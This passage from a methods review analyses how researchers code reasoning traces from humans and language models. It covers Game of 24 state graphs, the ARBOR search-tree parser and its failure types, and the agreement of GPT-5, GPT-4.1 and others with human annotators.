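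The arrows in these graphs stand for operations that link sets of available numbers, but they can also stand for subgoals. When a player says "I could use 6 × 4", the graph shows a subgoal arrow running backward from 24 to {4, 6}. The researchers also recorded the order of the operations, so a reader can see when a player returned to an earlier state as well as where the search branched. The graph leaves out remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which narrow the search without visiting any state.

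The researchers compared coders' graphs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to make two graphs identical, scaled by their size. Suppose one coder draws the constructed Game of 24 trace with all five operations, giving six nodes and five arrows, and another leaves out the operation 32 − 8 = 24. Removing one node and one arrow makes the graphs identical, so the distance is 2 / (6 + 5) = 0.18. The measure does not include the order of the arrows, so two coders who disagree about which attempt came first could still get a distance of 0.

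Two of the researchers coded the same 50 transcripts by hand and agreed with each other significantly better than any of seven language models agreed with them (p < 0.002 in every case). For the best three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the human-model distances still overlapped substantially with the distances between the two human coders, and the researchers describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. They add that the models' graphs captured the path from the start to the solution even where disagreement was high. This is less reassuring for a study of backtracking, because abandoned attempts lie off that path. The human coders had also helped design the scheme, so outsiders might agree with each other less.

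The savings were large, since coding by hand took about ten minutes per transcript and Claude's coding cost about 1.5 cents per transcript.

### What the graphs showed about people's search

Thinking aloud slowed people down a little but didn't clearly change how many puzzles they solved. A control group of 60 people who worked silently solved 53 percent of their puzzles, while people who thought aloud solved 49 percent of the same puzzles, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same puzzles were hard for both groups.

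People tried addition most often, closely followed by multiplication and subtraction, and tried division much less. They solved the 29 puzzles that require division 20 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the others, and 47 percent of the people who failed one of the 29 never tried to divide. Adults know how to divide, so most of those who never tried it had probably overlooked the option. A state graph shows which operations are missing, which Schoenfeld's timelines couldn't do, but it can't rule out that someone considered division without saying so.

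People's searches also resembled each other. People were much more likely to follow the same sequences of two or three operations than a program that made the same number of random legal moves. Failed attempts contained more operations than successful ones, partly because an attempt ended as soon as the player found a solution.

Only 9 percent of attempts contained a subgoal. People succeeded in 65 percent of the attempts with one subgoal, 53 percent of those with none and 47 percent of those with several. The researchers suggest that working backward can help, and that several subgoals may be a sign of difficulty. But the pattern was weaker or not significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick coded the transcripts instead of Claude. Both made more errors than Claude, so Claude's result is more reliable, but the finding still depends on which model does the coding.

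A later study with a similar method, *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026), went back to labels. In it, 189 people tried to correct false matchstick equations by moving a single stick. GPT-5.1 gave each utterance one of seven labels, such as proposing a move, evaluating it or recognizing the type of problem. When people solved a puzzle for the first time, they talked more but considered fewer candidate solutions. Labels suit this task because the solver often has to discover what kinds of moves are possible, for example that moving a stick can change a plus sign as well as a numeral. In a graph with a fixed list of operators, those moves would be treated as known from the start.

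### Dead states and dead ends

The Game of 24 has few enough possibilities for a computer to try them all. With four numbers, a player can choose from six pairs and four operations, which gives 24 options for the first step, then 12 for the second and 4 for the third. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* gives the product, 1,152, as the number of search paths in a four-number game of Countdown.

The 2025 paper represents each state by the numbers still available, as Wurgaft and colleagues do. A computer can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from any such state. If it is, the state is viable, and otherwise it is dead.

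*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) uses "dead end" differently, to mean a state short of the goal from which every directly reachable state has already been visited. The solver in the example trace is at {7, 24} after "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over". That state is dead, because no operation on 7 and 24 gives 24, but it isn't yet a dead end by this definition, because the solver hasn't tried 24 + 7. Conversely, a viable state such as {7, 8, 32} becomes a dead end if a player tries every next step from it, including 7 × 8 = 56, but fails to notice that 56 − 32 = 24.

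Lu and colleagues told models to write their steps in a fixed format, so that simple rules could check them. On a puzzle with 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. The fixed format makes coding very easy, but a model that has to follow it may search differently than it otherwise would.

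### From sentences to a tree

*ARBOR* works on traces in the model's ordinary wording. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, parses each trace by labeling every step with one of seven operations and rewriting its content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same statement.

| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Reaches a new result | Adds a node below the one it depends on |
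| Assume | Adopts a hypothesis | Opens a branch below the current node |
| Verify | Checks a result | Records the verdict on that result's node |
| Prune | Rejects a result or hypothesis | Closes its node and everything below |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | Marks its node as the answer |
| Restate | Repeats a result | Records the repetition |
| Meta | Adds no content, as in "Let me think" | None |

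A separate program, the engine, takes the parser's output and places each step in the search tree by fixed rules, so the same parse always produces the same tree. PAS-I divided the work similarly, but it moved back to an earlier node only after a contradiction, whereas the engine can attach a step to any earlier node whose content matches. Unlike LCoT2Tree, the engine doesn't need a summary of the finished solution, so a failed attempt gets its own place in the tree.

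In a puzzle with 2, 2, 3 and 3, for example, Qwen3-8B calculated (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and rejected it. Three steps later it wrote the same calculation with the numbers in a different order. The engine matched this to the closed node and recorded a repetition.

Wording still affects the tree when a step doesn't make clear what it builds on. In another trace, the model tried to make 44/3 from 4 and 9, wrote "Another angle", and later wrote "9*4=36". Because of the phrase "Another angle", the engine attached the multiplication to the starting position instead of the earlier attempt. If the model had changed its approach without saying so, the engine might have attached the step elsewhere.

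The engine then uses the task's rules to check whether each derived result follows from what the model has established, whether each node is viable, and whether a final answer is correct. It tests viability in the Game of 24 by trying the arithmetic on the remaining numbers, in logic puzzles by comparing the node with the puzzle's unique solution, and in planning problems by running a planning program from the current state.

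The researchers checked the parser on 120 traces with 46,984 steps. A stronger model labeled these, other models labeled them again, and a person settled the disagreements. The parser was at least 89 percent accurate on every task, not counting confusions that don't affect the tree. It extracted exactly the right content from about 78 to 85 percent of the steps that had any, and the engine needs that content to place a step. The researchers also used these traces to develop the parser, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

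### The example trace as a state graph

With viability added, the constructed Game of 24 trace looks like this:

```
{4,7,8,8} --8×4--> {7,8,32} --32−8--> {7,24}
 viable             viable             dead
    |
{4,7,8,8} --8÷8--> {1,4,7} --7−1--> {4,6} --6×4--> {24}
 viable             viable           viable         solved
```

The state {7, 8, 32} is viable because 7 × 8 − 32 = 24.

*ARBOR* calls a switch justified if the model leaves a line of work that can no longer succeed, and premature if the line is still viable. Sentence 4, "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1", could be either. The switch is justified if the solver is leaving {7, 24}, but premature if the solver is giving up on 8 × 4 altogether, because that abandons {7, 8, 32}, which is still viable.

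Under the written definition, the node to test is the one that the step leaves, which suggests {7, 24}. But one of the published examples supports a different reading. In a puzzle with 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model planned to multiply 12 by 2 and tried to make the 2 from the other numbers. It considered subtracting something from 7, then switched to 12 − 8. Subtracting from 7 could not have worked, because it needed a 5, which 1 and 8 can't make. The program still recorded an abandonment, because the plan as a whole was solvable as 12 × (8 − 7 + 1). By that standard, sentence 4 is premature. The cases differ, though, in that the solver in the example trace noticed that the last state had failed, while the model in the published example never judged its last idea.

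Other definitions don't settle the question. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to stay with a "promising thought", one that can lead to a correct answer. Sentences 2 and 3 would probably form a single thought, but they pass through a viable state and end in a dead one. *SmartSwitch* (2025) measures premature switching with a threshold of 100 tokens. The first attempt is much shorter, so the switch would presumably count as premature whatever the numbers were.

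To see how little the wording reveals, compare three versions of sentences 2 and 3, each followed by the same sentence 4:

| Sentences 2 and 3 | Last state | State before it | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me try 8 × 4 = 32." "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over." | {7, 24}, dead | {7, 8, 32}, viable | Depends on the node |
| "Let me try 8 × 8 = 64." "64 ÷ 4 = 16, but the 7 is left over." | {7, 16}, dead | {4, 7, 64}, dead | Justified |
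| "Let me try 7 × 8 = 56." "8 × 4 = 32, but both are too big." | {32, 56}, viable | {4, 8, 56}, viable | Premature |

In the third version, the solver only had to subtract 32 from 56. A coder using the scheme of Li, Fan and colleagues could label sentences 2 to 4 as Implement, Implement and Explore in every version. All three versions also have the same cue word in the same place.

A premature switch can be a reasonable choice. Only one of the 48 paths that continue from {7, 8, 32} reaches 24, and the solver couldn't have known it existed without looking for it. Viability measures whether a solution was possible, not whether a sensible player would have pursued it next.

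### The shape of the search on three tasks

The researchers applied the program to 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B, three for each problem. Besides the Game of 24, they used ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and PlanBench, a set of planning problems such as restacking blocks.

| | ZebraLogic | Game of 24 | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 78% | 26% |
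| Typical tree | A deep chain, split at a few assumptions | A shallow fan of attempts | A single chain |
| Maximum depth of a typical trace | 23 | 7 | 16 |

The model changed its line of reasoning about every 40 steps in ZebraLogic and every 7 steps in the Game of 24, where it mostly tried new combinations from the same starting position. A tree for the Game of 24 can be deeper than the three operations a solution needs, because goals such as "make 8" also have nodes.

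The fan resembles the pattern that de Groot found in chess players, which Simon and Newell explained by the limits of short-term memory. Qwen3-8B mostly went back to the beginning even though its earlier text was available, so limited memory isn't the only possible cause. The model may have learned the habit from human-written text, or the game may be too short for any other pattern to help.

The three shapes also show that a count of branches means little unless the reader knows the task, since the same model branched constantly in one task and hardly at all in another.

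### Eleven kinds of failure

*ARBOR* defines each failure as a relation between a step and the tree before it. The next table gives two measures of the harm each failure does. The region opened is the median share of a trace's tokens spent in the part of the search that the failure starts. The odds ratio is the odds of a wrong answer in traces that contain the failure, divided by the odds in traces of the same length on the same task that don't.

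| Failure | What the model does | Region opened (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives an earlier result again | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Derivation after pruning | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check when nothing has changed | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Sets a subgoal again without having made progress | 0.3 | 1.28 |
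| **Underthinking** | | | |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that is still viable | 20.8 | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 46.7 | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or rechecking with a correct solution in hand | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| **Unsupported deduction** | | | |
| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 4.9 | 10.12 |
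| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results don't permit | 2.6 | 2.90 |
| False rejection | Rejects a viable hypothesis for a false reason | 37.5 | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records a check that its own results contradict | 0.4 | 1.70 |

Two of the odds ratios are extreme because of how the behaviors are defined. Premature finalization means giving an answer that fails the test of correctness, so it is bound to be associated with wrong answers. When the researchers counted only cases in which the model later revised the answer, the ratio fell to 2.11. A post-answer attempt can occur only after the model has found a correct solution, and most traces that reach that point end with a correct answer.

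The ratio for infeasible derivation is more informative. In the Game of 24, 65 percent of wrong answers depended on at least one infeasible derivation, compared with 1 percent of correct answers. In a puzzle with 4, 6, 8 and 10, for example, the model calculated 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its next check flagged the unused 4 but not the reused 8. Both calculations are correct as arithmetic, so a coder has to track the available numbers to see the error.

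For branch abandonment, the ratio over all three tasks is close to 1. Comparing only traces of the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty, gives 0.83, with a margin of error that includes 1. But traces with an abandonment were more likely to end in a wrong answer on PlanBench and less likely to in the Game of 24, with no significant difference on ZebraLogic. Models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters abandoned viable branches at about the same rate.

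The researchers conclude that underthinking mainly wastes tokens, but their measure probably overstates the waste. The measured region starts when the model abandons a branch and ends when the model returns to it, or at the end of the trace if it never does. If sentence 4 of the example trace counts as an abandonment, the region includes everything from there on, including the solution.

Time spent in dead states seems to be a bigger problem for traces that ran out of tokens. These used 56 percent of their tokens in steps whose only failure was working from a dead state, compared with 43 percent for traces that finished. The model also went back to 23 percent of the dead regions it had left, in most cases without ever having explicitly rejected the region. Backtracking in the strict sense can therefore lead to a state no better than the one the model has just left.

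### What the experts confirmed

Four researchers in language processing judged 422 cards, each showing a flagged step in context. The tree flagged some of the steps, and simpler methods flagged the others based on wording, the model's confidence or a single step's apparent correctness. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the researchers confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged. The table shows the strongest simple method for each kind of failure, with all figures in percent.

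| | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Simple method: precision | Simple method: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 64 | 37 | 62 | 45 |
| Underthinking (abandonment only) | 32 | 71 | 27 | 62 |
| Post-answer attempt | 77 | 87 | 11 | 13 |
| Unsupported deduction | 78 | 80 | 11 | 11 |

The tree was far better at finding post-answer attempts and unsupported deductions. For abandonment, which matters most to a study of backtracking, it did only slightly better than a search for switch words. The experts confirmed 14 of the 44 steps the tree flagged and 12 of the 44 the search flagged. The recall figures are based on only 21 confirmed steps and leave out any abandonment that both methods missed.

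Part of the difficulty is that the text rarely shows whether an attempt was still viable. The experts couldn't decide on 11 cards. After seeing the path to the abandoned node and the result of the viability test, they settled nine of these and agreed with the test on seven of the nine, but the tree's precision stayed at 32 percent. In some of the remaining cases, the experts may have missed a solution as easy to overlook as 7 × 8 − 32. In others, they may have thought that the model hadn't abandoned the state, or that it had abandoned a different one. Only one expert read each card, so the study didn't measure how often two experts would have agreed.

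The researchers also used the tree to test an assumption behind some attempts to improve models. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) proposed making words such as "alternatively" less likely for a while after a model starts a new thought, so that it explores that thought more thoroughly. But half of the steps that *ARBOR* found by such words left a branch that was already dead. The researchers conclude that penalizing these words would suppress justified backtracking as often as underthinking. By their own labels, the ratio may be even worse, because only 3.3 percent of the steps with switch words met the program's definition of abandonment. Searching for these words also missed three quarters of the abandonments that the program found.

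Sequences of labels do better than single words. For the Game of 24, the researchers trained a classifier to tell branch abandonments from similar steps at which the model could have abandoned a viable branch but didn't. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random abandonment above a random comparison step, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.91 with the full state of the tree and 0.81 with only the preceding operation labels and the position in the trace. The model typically abandoned a branch when it started a new calculation without having judged its latest idea. Labels can therefore show when an abandonment is likely, but not whether the branch was viable.

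The counts of failures also separated wrong answers from correct ones better than the simple methods did. With trace length removed, the tree scored 0.95 and five simple methods combined scored 0.91, but knowing only which task a trace came from gave 0.84. The comparison favors the tree because only its tests can use the correct solution.

### Where the method applies

All these results come from Qwen3 models. The researchers adapted the parser to how these models write, and they say that using it on another family would require adjusting and checking it again. The parser would have fewer steps to extract from a model that left more of them unstated.

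The engine also needs a task with a finite set of possibilities and an answer that a computer can check. The researchers exclude mathematical proof and open-ended reasoning, where a program can't readily represent the state or decide whether a branch is viable. The olympiad problems that Li, Fan and colleagues coded have checkable answers, but no fixed list of possible steps. A coder could still draw a tree for such a problem and mark where the model went back. But to decide whether the model was right to go back, someone would again have to judge how promising the abandoned idea was.

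## How reliable the annotation is

For most of the problems that researchers have coded, no program can calculate the solver's state, so the labels depend on judgment. Assessing their reliability requires knowing how often two people choose the same label, how often a model chooses the label a person would, and whether a different annotator would change the study's conclusions. Of these, the two studies that applied Schoenfeld's categories to model traces report only how well models agree with people.

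### Agreement between people

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that they trained annotators on the SAT traces until their agreement reached a certain level, but they don't give the level in the paper or its appendices. Li, Fan and colleagues give no figure for human agreement on the olympiad traces and don't say how many people labeled each sentence.

GPT-5 chose the human label for 86 percent of the sentences, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two trained people would agree. If they agreed on 95 percent, GPT-5 would often be breaking rules that people can follow. If they agreed on only 80 percent, GPT-5 would match the gold labels more often than a second person would, and many of its mismatches would be on sentences that the guidebook doesn't settle.

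Xu, Khatri and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective annotation, such as tagging objects in an image, from subjective annotation, in which people infer a theoretical concept from cues in the text. Listing the numbers still available in the Game of 24 is objective, but labeling a sentence as Explore or Plan is subjective, and people often disagree on subjective labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts coded how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The experts agreed on 77.5 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58, although kappa was 0.91 for whether the response contained an explicit apology. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators who later labeled the same items again gave a different answer about a quarter of the time.

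*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) is one study of traces that reports human agreement. A model coded 626 traces as graphs, and three experts reviewed 25 of them. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6 percent of the annotations and with the model on 95.7 percent. But they seem to have been accepting or rejecting the model's annotations, which is easier than coding a trace from scratch. If each expert had rejected 4.3 percent of the annotations at random, two experts would still have agreed on 0.957² + 0.043² = 91.8 percent. The experts seldom objected, but the figures are little evidence that they objected to the same annotations.

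A model can agree with a human annotator more closely than another person does. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) first used a model as one of two annotators, then replaced it with a person. Kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on whether a response contained a correction, but rose from 0.42 to either 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both) on the full five-level scale. The model identified corrections much as the first annotator did, but merged levels that people kept separate. The study's main result was the same in both rounds, with eleven corrections in one group of responses and none in the control group.

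### GPT-4.1 on the SAT traces

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three models as annotators of the SAT traces. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs and sentences for which each model's label matched the human label.

| | No guidebook | Guidebook | Guidebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paragraphs** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.0 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
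| **Sentences** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.0 | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 57.7 | 60.9 |

The guidebook added 26 to 30 percentage points for paragraphs but only 6 to 10 for sentences, probably because the paragraph rules are less intuitive. A model can guess roughly what "Verify" means for a sentence, but not that the paragraph label "General" mostly stops applying after the first attempt. Even with the guidebook and examples, the best model labeled nearly a third of the sentences differently from the human annotation.

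The paper then reports a much better result. It sets aside 30 percent of the data to test small classifiers such as BERT, and on this part GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 80.5 percent and a kappa of 0.764. BERT has a kappa of 0.671. If GPT-4.1 scored 80.5 percent on this part and 68.1 percent overall, it must have scored about 63 percent on the rest:

(68.1 − 0.3 × 80.5) / 0.7 = 62.8

The test part has about 930 sentences, so a random split of sentences would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points. This gap is almost 18 points, and the paper doesn't explain it. The confusion matrices, which show how often an annotator gave each label to sentences of each true kind, are also inconsistent. Sentences whose true label is Verify make up 20.3 percent of the matrix for GPT-4.1 and 18.4 percent of the matrix for BERT, although both should describe the same test sentences. Perhaps the researchers scored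 the two annotators on slightly different data, or changed the instructions between experiments.

Until someone clears this up, 68 percent is the safer figure because it covers all the labeled sentences. If chance agreement is the same as in the test part, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.61. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of automatic annotation is "not very high".

### GPT-5's kappa on the olympiad traces

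For the olympiad study, Li, Fan and colleagues hand-labeled the responses to nine of their 100 problems. They report 7,067 labeled sentences, but the entries in each of their confusion matrices add up to 7,799.

The 7,067 sentences are probably only those from reasoning models, with the other 732 coming from ordinary ones. The published accuracies fit this split almost exactly. GPT-5 would have labeled 6,079 of the 7,067 sentences correctly and 654 of the 732, which gives the paper's figures of 86.02 and 89.34 percent. Together that makes 6,733 of 7,799, or 86.33 percent, the published overall accuracy. So the mismatch seems to be a mistake in the description, and it doesn't affect the scores.

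Readers can also use the matrices to check kappa. For each label, the table shows the number of gold sentences, the number of sentences GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each gave that label, and the percentage of the gold sentences each model found.

| | Gold | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Found by GPT-5 (%) | Found by GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 289 | 295 | 329 | 90 | 95 |
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 | 73 | 87 |
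| Plan | 774 | 637 | 890 | 75 | 88 |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 | 95 | 92 |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 562 | 91 | 79 |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 | 87 | 68 |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 | 72 | 92 |
| Answer | 416 | 458 | 411 | 97 | 94 |

Chance agreement is the sum, over all eight labels, of the label's share in the gold set times its share in GPT-5's labels. Implement contributes most, with 2,666/7,799 × 2,976/7,799 = 0.130. Analyze adds 0.026, Verify 0.024 and the other five labels 0.023 between them. More precisely, the total is 0.2026, so:

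kappa = (0.8633 − 0.2026) / (1 − 0.2026) = 0.829

This agrees with the published figure. It is a good score for eight categories, and clearly better than the scores on the SAT traces. But the improvement can't be credited to GPT-5 alone, because the guidebook, the problems and the annotator all changed between the studies, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well on the new data.

### Equal kappas, different amounts of checking

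GPT-4.1's kappa is 0.827. Li, Fan and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it had the highest agreement, but it labeled only 18 more of the 7,799 sentences correctly than GPT-4.1 did. On this evidence, either model would have been a reasonable choice.

The choice of annotating model would have changed the results. GPT-5 labeled 1,249 sentences Verify, 9 percent too many, and GPT-4.1 labeled 855, about a quarter too few. On the same text, a researcher would report that 16 percent of the sentences are checks using GPT-5, 11 percent using GPT-4.1, and 18 percent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a lower kappa of 0.76.

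Kappa doesn't show this because it counts every disagreement equally, whatever its direction. An annotator that misses 100 checks and wrongly labels 100 other sentences as checks still gets the total right. GPT-4.1 missed 366 of the gold Verify sentences and wrongly added only 73, so its total was too low. It labeled 151 of the missed sentences Analyze, 67 Plan and 64 Monitor. Some of the 67 may be announcements such as "let's double-check", which resemble plans.

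A statement such as "DeepSeek-R1 spends 10 percent of its text on verification" therefore depends on the annotator as well as the model. Comparisons between models are safer, provided the same annotator makes the same kinds of error on both. Qwen3-32B's amount of Verify text differed by a factor of 15 between reasoning on and reasoning off, a difference far too large for a change of annotator to remove. But a small difference in how clearly checks are marked in each model's text could produce the gap between the Verify shares of DeepSeek-R1 (10.2 percent) and Phi-4-Reasoning (8.9 percent).

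GPT-5 also understates analysis and overstates execution. It correctly labeled only 73 percent of the true Analyze sentences and labeled another 16 percent (225 sentences) as Implement. This may distort the results more for a model whose analysis contains many symbols than for one that reasons in words. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that the 225 sentences are a small part of the whole dataset, and they conclude that the labels are reliable enough for their analyses.

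### Errors in transitions

A transition involves two labels, so it is correct only if both labels are correct. If each label has an 86 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, both labels are correct 74 percent of the time (0.86 × 0.86), and all labels in a sequence of three are correct 64 percent of the time.

The annotation is less reliable for sequences of difficult labels. GPT-5 found 91 percent of the Explore sentences but only 72 percent of the Monitor sentences, so it would correctly record about 66 percent of the transitions from Explore to Monitor. For Analyze→Verify→Analyze, the sequence that the shortened model L1 had lost most clearly, the figure is 0.73 × 0.87 × 0.73, or about 47 percent.

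Errors also create transitions that aren't in the text. The version of the SAT study in the conference proceedings gives probabilities for the transition matrix, which allow a rough calculation. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, an Implement sentence is followed by another Implement sentence 63 percent of the time and by Verify 18 percent of the time. A thousand Implement sentences would therefore lead to 180 real Implement→Verify transitions. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 made the same errors on this text as on the olympiad traces, they would record the following:

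| | Real transitions recorded | False transitions recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 149 | 29 | 178 |
| GPT-4.1 | 113 | 11 | 124 |

GPT-5's total number of transitions is almost right only because it missed 31 and added 29 false ones. About two thirds of the false transitions come from calculations followed by more calculation, where GPT-5 labeled the second as a check. These figures leave out pairs in which the first sentence isn't really Implement, so the actual number of false transitions would be higher.

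The choice of annotator matters most for the regression on correct answers, where Explore→Analyze had a positive coefficient and Explore→Verify a negative one. GPT-5 labels about 5 percent of Analyze sentences as Verify, and GPT-4.1 labels 13 percent of Verify sentences as Analyze. Changing the annotator would therefore move some transitions from Explore→Verify to Explore→Analyze. The coefficients may well keep their opposite signs, but checking this would require fitting the regression again with GPT-4.1's labels.

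Labeling mistakes also matter more when a label is rare. A trace of 80 sentences might contain only four or five labeled Monitor, so one mistake changes the count by a fifth or more. Such mistakes can cancel out over thousands of sentences, but the regression uses counts from single traces. Random errors usually pull a coefficient toward zero, while errors that depend on how the model writes can push it in either direction.

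### Errors that come in runs

The 74 percent figure assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, which is doubtful for a trace. Suppose a model checks its answer by substituting it back into the equation and working through six lines of algebra. An annotator that doesn't recognize the substitution as a check may also misread the lines that follow.

Labeling errors affect fewer transitions when they are consecutive than when they are scattered. If 14 of 100 sentences have the wrong label and no two are adjacent, up to 28 of the 99 transitions are wrong. If the 14 form a single run, at most 15 are wrong. But a run can distort the interpretation more, because it may remove an entire check from the record, while scattered errors would leave most of the check visible.

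The instructions for GPT-5 may encourage runs of the same label. Each new batch of sentences came with GPT-5's earlier labels, which helps with consistency but also means that one mistaken label can lead to another. For example, if GPT-5 labels the start of a check as Explore, it may label the rest of the check as Explore too.

Li, Fan and colleagues don't report how much this matters. They could find out by having GPT-5 label the gold traces three times, once given its own earlier labels, once given the human labels and once given none. If it were much more accurate with the human labels than with its own, errors would be spreading from batch to batch. Such errors would also affect the labels for reasoning models more than those for ordinary models, because a trace of several hundred sentences has many more batches than a short answer. GPT-5 was 3 points less accurate on reasoning traces,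 though those are probably harder to label anyway.

### Where units begin

All these figures take the software's division into sentences as given. Van Enschot and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Our Wild Data*, accept that dividing a text into units and assigning categories depend on each other. In the constructed Game of 24 trace, for example, sentence 3 is half calculation and half judgment. A coder who could split it could label the parts Implement and Verify, but one who has to keep it whole must drop one of those labels.

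If the rules let coders choose their own boundaries, they may agree about most of the text and still disagree about the structure. Suppose coder A labels a passage of 40 words as one Verify unit, and coder B labels the first 10 words Plan and the other 30 Verify. They agree on 75 percent of the words, but only B has recorded a transition. A similar problem may explain why Roytburg and colleagues found low agreement on the number of backtracking steps in a trace but much better agreement on whether it contained any.

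Splitting the text with software avoids this disagreement but doesn't settle which division is right. Someone still has to decide how to treat equations on separate lines, lists of cases and sentences interrupted by formulas, which are common in mathematical traces. Two programs with different rules would produce different numbers of Implement→Implement transitions from the same text.

### Conclusions that depend on the annotator

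The best general evidence on how annotation errors affect conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 annotation tasks that already had human labels, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labeled the same texts using several versions of the instructions, producing 13 million labels.

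The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the human labels and again with each model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed a difference in the opposite direction.

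By this standard, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about half the time. These error rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A procedure that picked its conclusions at random, half of them "no difference", would be wrong 62.5 percent of the time. Missed differences were more common than false ones. The error rate was highest for results close to the threshold of significance, where it approached 70 percent.

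Differences in the models' accuracy accounted for only 8 percent of the explained variation in risk, and the wording of the instructions for less than 1 percent. Yet someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and instructions. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant one.

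Baumann and colleagues also found no relationship between how well people agreed on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions. However, they had removed the texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Agreement on the remaining texts was almost certain to be high, and it varied too little for a relationship to be easy to detect. The finding is therefore not good evidence that studies of traces can do without human agreement figures.

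The 31 percent figure shouldn't be applied directly to trace coding. The models behind it were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and they labeled tweets, news articles and similar texts. They could write at most 20 tokens per label, whereas GPT-5 had a long guidebook and gave a reason for each choice. The main lesson still applies, because the confusion matrices for the olympiad traces show two annotators of equal accuracy making very different errors. Findings based on large differences, such as the greater share of Explore in reasoning traces, are fairly safe, but a different annotator could change findings that depend on the sizes of several dozen moderate coefficients.

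Two models can also make the same mistake. If both treat "Wait" as a sign of Monitor, they will agree on the label for "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1", although the guidebook labels it Explore. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on models that diagnose why students fail in mathematics tutoring, cites a study in which models produced coherent accounts of learning strategies that didn't match what real learners did. An annotator biased toward the sequence of analysis, execution and checking might similarly make a trace look more orderly than it is.

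### Measuring and reducing the errors

The easiest improvement would be for two people to label the same few hundred sentences without seeing each other's labels or a model's, and for the researchers to publish the level of agreement for each label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of the patterns of disagreement. If the sentences are treated as independent, GPT-5's kappa of 0.829 has a margin of error of about 0.01 either way, which is several times the difference between its kappa and GPT-4.1's. The true margin is wider because the sentences come from only nine problems.

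Human labels also need checking, and models can help. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes two rounds of human ratings for English–Hindi and English–Thai translations that hardly agreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. This didn't prove which ratings were right, but it suggested that the round with lower agreement had problems, so the researchers knew which one to examine.

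Using several models as annotators is now affordable, and Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that panels of models are already common in evaluating AI systems. A majority vote helps only if the models make different mistakes, and *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that models from different companies can make correlated errors. In the olympiad matrices, all four annotators labeled at least 100 Analyze sentences as Implement, which gives some reason for concern, though the matrices don't show whether these were the same sentences. Repeating the whole analysis with each annotator and reporting the range of results would be more informative than merging the labels first.

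Researchers can also correct a share for known error rates:

true share = (recorded share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

GPT-5 detects 86.8 percent of the real Verify sentences and wrongly labels 3.8 percent of other sentences as Verify. GPT-4.1's rates are 68.1 and 1.1 percent. If GPT-5 labels 10 percent of the sentences in a new trace as Verify, the corrected share is (10 − 3.8) / (86.8 − 3.8) × 100, or about 7.5 percent. If GPT-4.1 labels 10 percent, it is about 13.3 percent.

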